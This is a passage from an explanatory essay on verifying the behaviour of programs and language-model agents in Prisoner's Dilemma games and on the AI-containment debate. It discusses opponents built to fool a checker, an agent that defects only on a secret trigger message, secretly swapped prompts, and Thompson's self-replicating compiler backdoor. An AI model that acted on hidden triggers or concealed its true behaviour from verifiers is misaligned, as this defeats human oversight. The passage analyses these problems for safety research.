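Pérez-Acle also ran 2.2 million random programs to see how often the hard cases occur. Only 1.6% of them opened the safe. Among the longest programs that did, a test of the first eight steps missed 30%, but a test of the first 32 missed only 0.2%.

The results were very different when opponents were written to defeat a particular checker. Pérez-Acle built eight checkers and used the contrarian trick to generate opponents for each. Seven of the checkers were wrong about their own opponents every time, whatever the deadline. The eighth, which ran its opponents until their deadline, was always right.

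A high average success rate therefore doesn't protect a player whose opponent has read the predictor. Suppose a predictor is right about 99% of the programs people usually submit. An opponent who finds a defector that the predictor misclassifies as a cooperator can submit that program in every match, earning 3 each time while the predictor's owner earns 0. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to an arbitrarily small positive number, a concession absent from an earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). But even a tiny error rate offers little protection if opponents can look for the errors.

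Other opponents gain from being trusted, so they have a reason to make their programs easy to verify, as they do when they face FairBot_k. Similarly, programmers have to write certain extension programs for the Linux kernel in a form that a verifier can handle, because the kernel accepts them only if the verifier can prove them safe.

Pérez-Acle recommends rules that a program can satisfy by doing something visible, such as publishing a signed record before it acts, because observers can confirm what a program has done but cannot, in general, confirm what it will never do.

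These incentives help only if players have a verifiable program that is capable enough for the task, and nobody can currently offer one as capable as a large language model. A player could instead put a short ordinary program around the model, let that program choose between C and D, and leave all other work to the model. The opponent would then only have to verify the short program and check that the model can't alter it.

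### Two agents with published weights

Suppose that Ada and Ben each use a language-model agent to decide whether to share some data, with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Both publish their models' weights. Each agent has an hour to decide, and can use tools and a file of notes from earlier jobs. To predict what Ben's agent will do, Ada's agent needs to know the following:

| Information | Can Ben provide it in advance? | Remaining difficulty |
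|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | They reveal little until somebody runs the model |
| Prompt and memory | Yes, unless they are confidential | Ben can edit them at the last moment |
| Tools | Partly | Some, such as search engines, run on other companies' computers |
| Sampling seed, which fixes the model's random choices | Yes | Different hardware can round numbers differently and change the output |
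| What the outside world returns | No | The web pages and messages may not exist yet |

Ben's agent must stop within an hour, so undecidability isn't an obstacle here. Ada also has enough compute to run 100 copies of it at once, provided that the two agents have some way to avoid simulating each other forever. If Ben's agent had a 3% chance of defecting, all 100 copies would cooperate less than 5% of the time. Even at that risk, cooperating earns Ada 1.94 on average, compared with 1 for defecting if Ben's agent would respond by defecting too.

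Information from outside is a bigger problem. Ben's agent might defect only if it receives a particular message during the real decision, and none of the 100 test runs would include that message. Ada and Ben could avoid this by disconnecting both agents from the internet while they decide.

The first obstacle is that Ada doesn't know whether Ben will run the files he published. If he can secretly change the prompt, he can tell his agent to defect and earn 3 instead of 2, however carefully Ada has tested the published version. If Ada can do the same, Duclaux and colleagues' theorem on undetectable deviations applies, and mutual defection is the only outcome of a pure equilibrium, however much computing power either of them has.

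### Is the published code the code that runs?

Players in a program game don't face this doubt, because a referee runs exactly the code they submitted. *Math for AI safety* describes full transparency as a feature of "the source-code model", and notes that people use contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments credible.

A program's source code may not show everything the program does. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, with a hidden change. It inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and it inserted the same hidden change whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The source code of both programs looked normal.

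Ada and Ben could replace the referee with a neutral company that runs both agents from the published files. They could also use chips that sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded. Ada would then have to trust the chips' manufacturer instead of Ben. Melo and colleagues mention "compliant hardware" as part of another proposal for provably safe AI, but don't discuss how it would work.

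A contract could remove the need to read any code. Suppose a court can see who defected and fines each defector more than one unit. If Ada cooperates, Ben now earns less than 2 by defecting, and if she defects, he earns less than 0. Cooperating is better for him in both cases, whichever program he runs.

### What each side sees as the main barrier

Three other limits apply even to programs that are certain to halt: the computation needed to check them, the lack of a precise specification, and doubt about which code is running. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the specification is simply that the opponent outputs C.

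Alignment is much harder to specify. In an example from Großmann, an AI helps a company optimise protein binding for a medicine. A new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, so the same work could help somebody cause harm. Whether the AI should have helped depends on facts that nobody knew at the time.

The participants in the dispute emphasise different limits:

| Authors | Main barrier |
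|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Undecidability |
| Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues | Undecidability |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Cost for a fixed system, undecidability for one that rewrites itself |
| Pérez-Acle | Undecidability without a time limit, cost with one |
| Großmann | Lack of a specification, then the difficulty of guaranteeing that a system meets it |
| Melo and colleagues | Lack of a specification, once a system is certain to halt |
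| CSER | The complexity of real programs |

Much of the disagreement is about which systems to consider. Those who emphasise undecidability consider AI that can run any code for any length of time, while their critics expect developers to restrict the AI. Neither side treats uncertainty about which program is running as the main barrier, probably because both are mostly concerned with developers checking their own systems. A developer usually knows which program is running, but a player facing someone else's agent may not.
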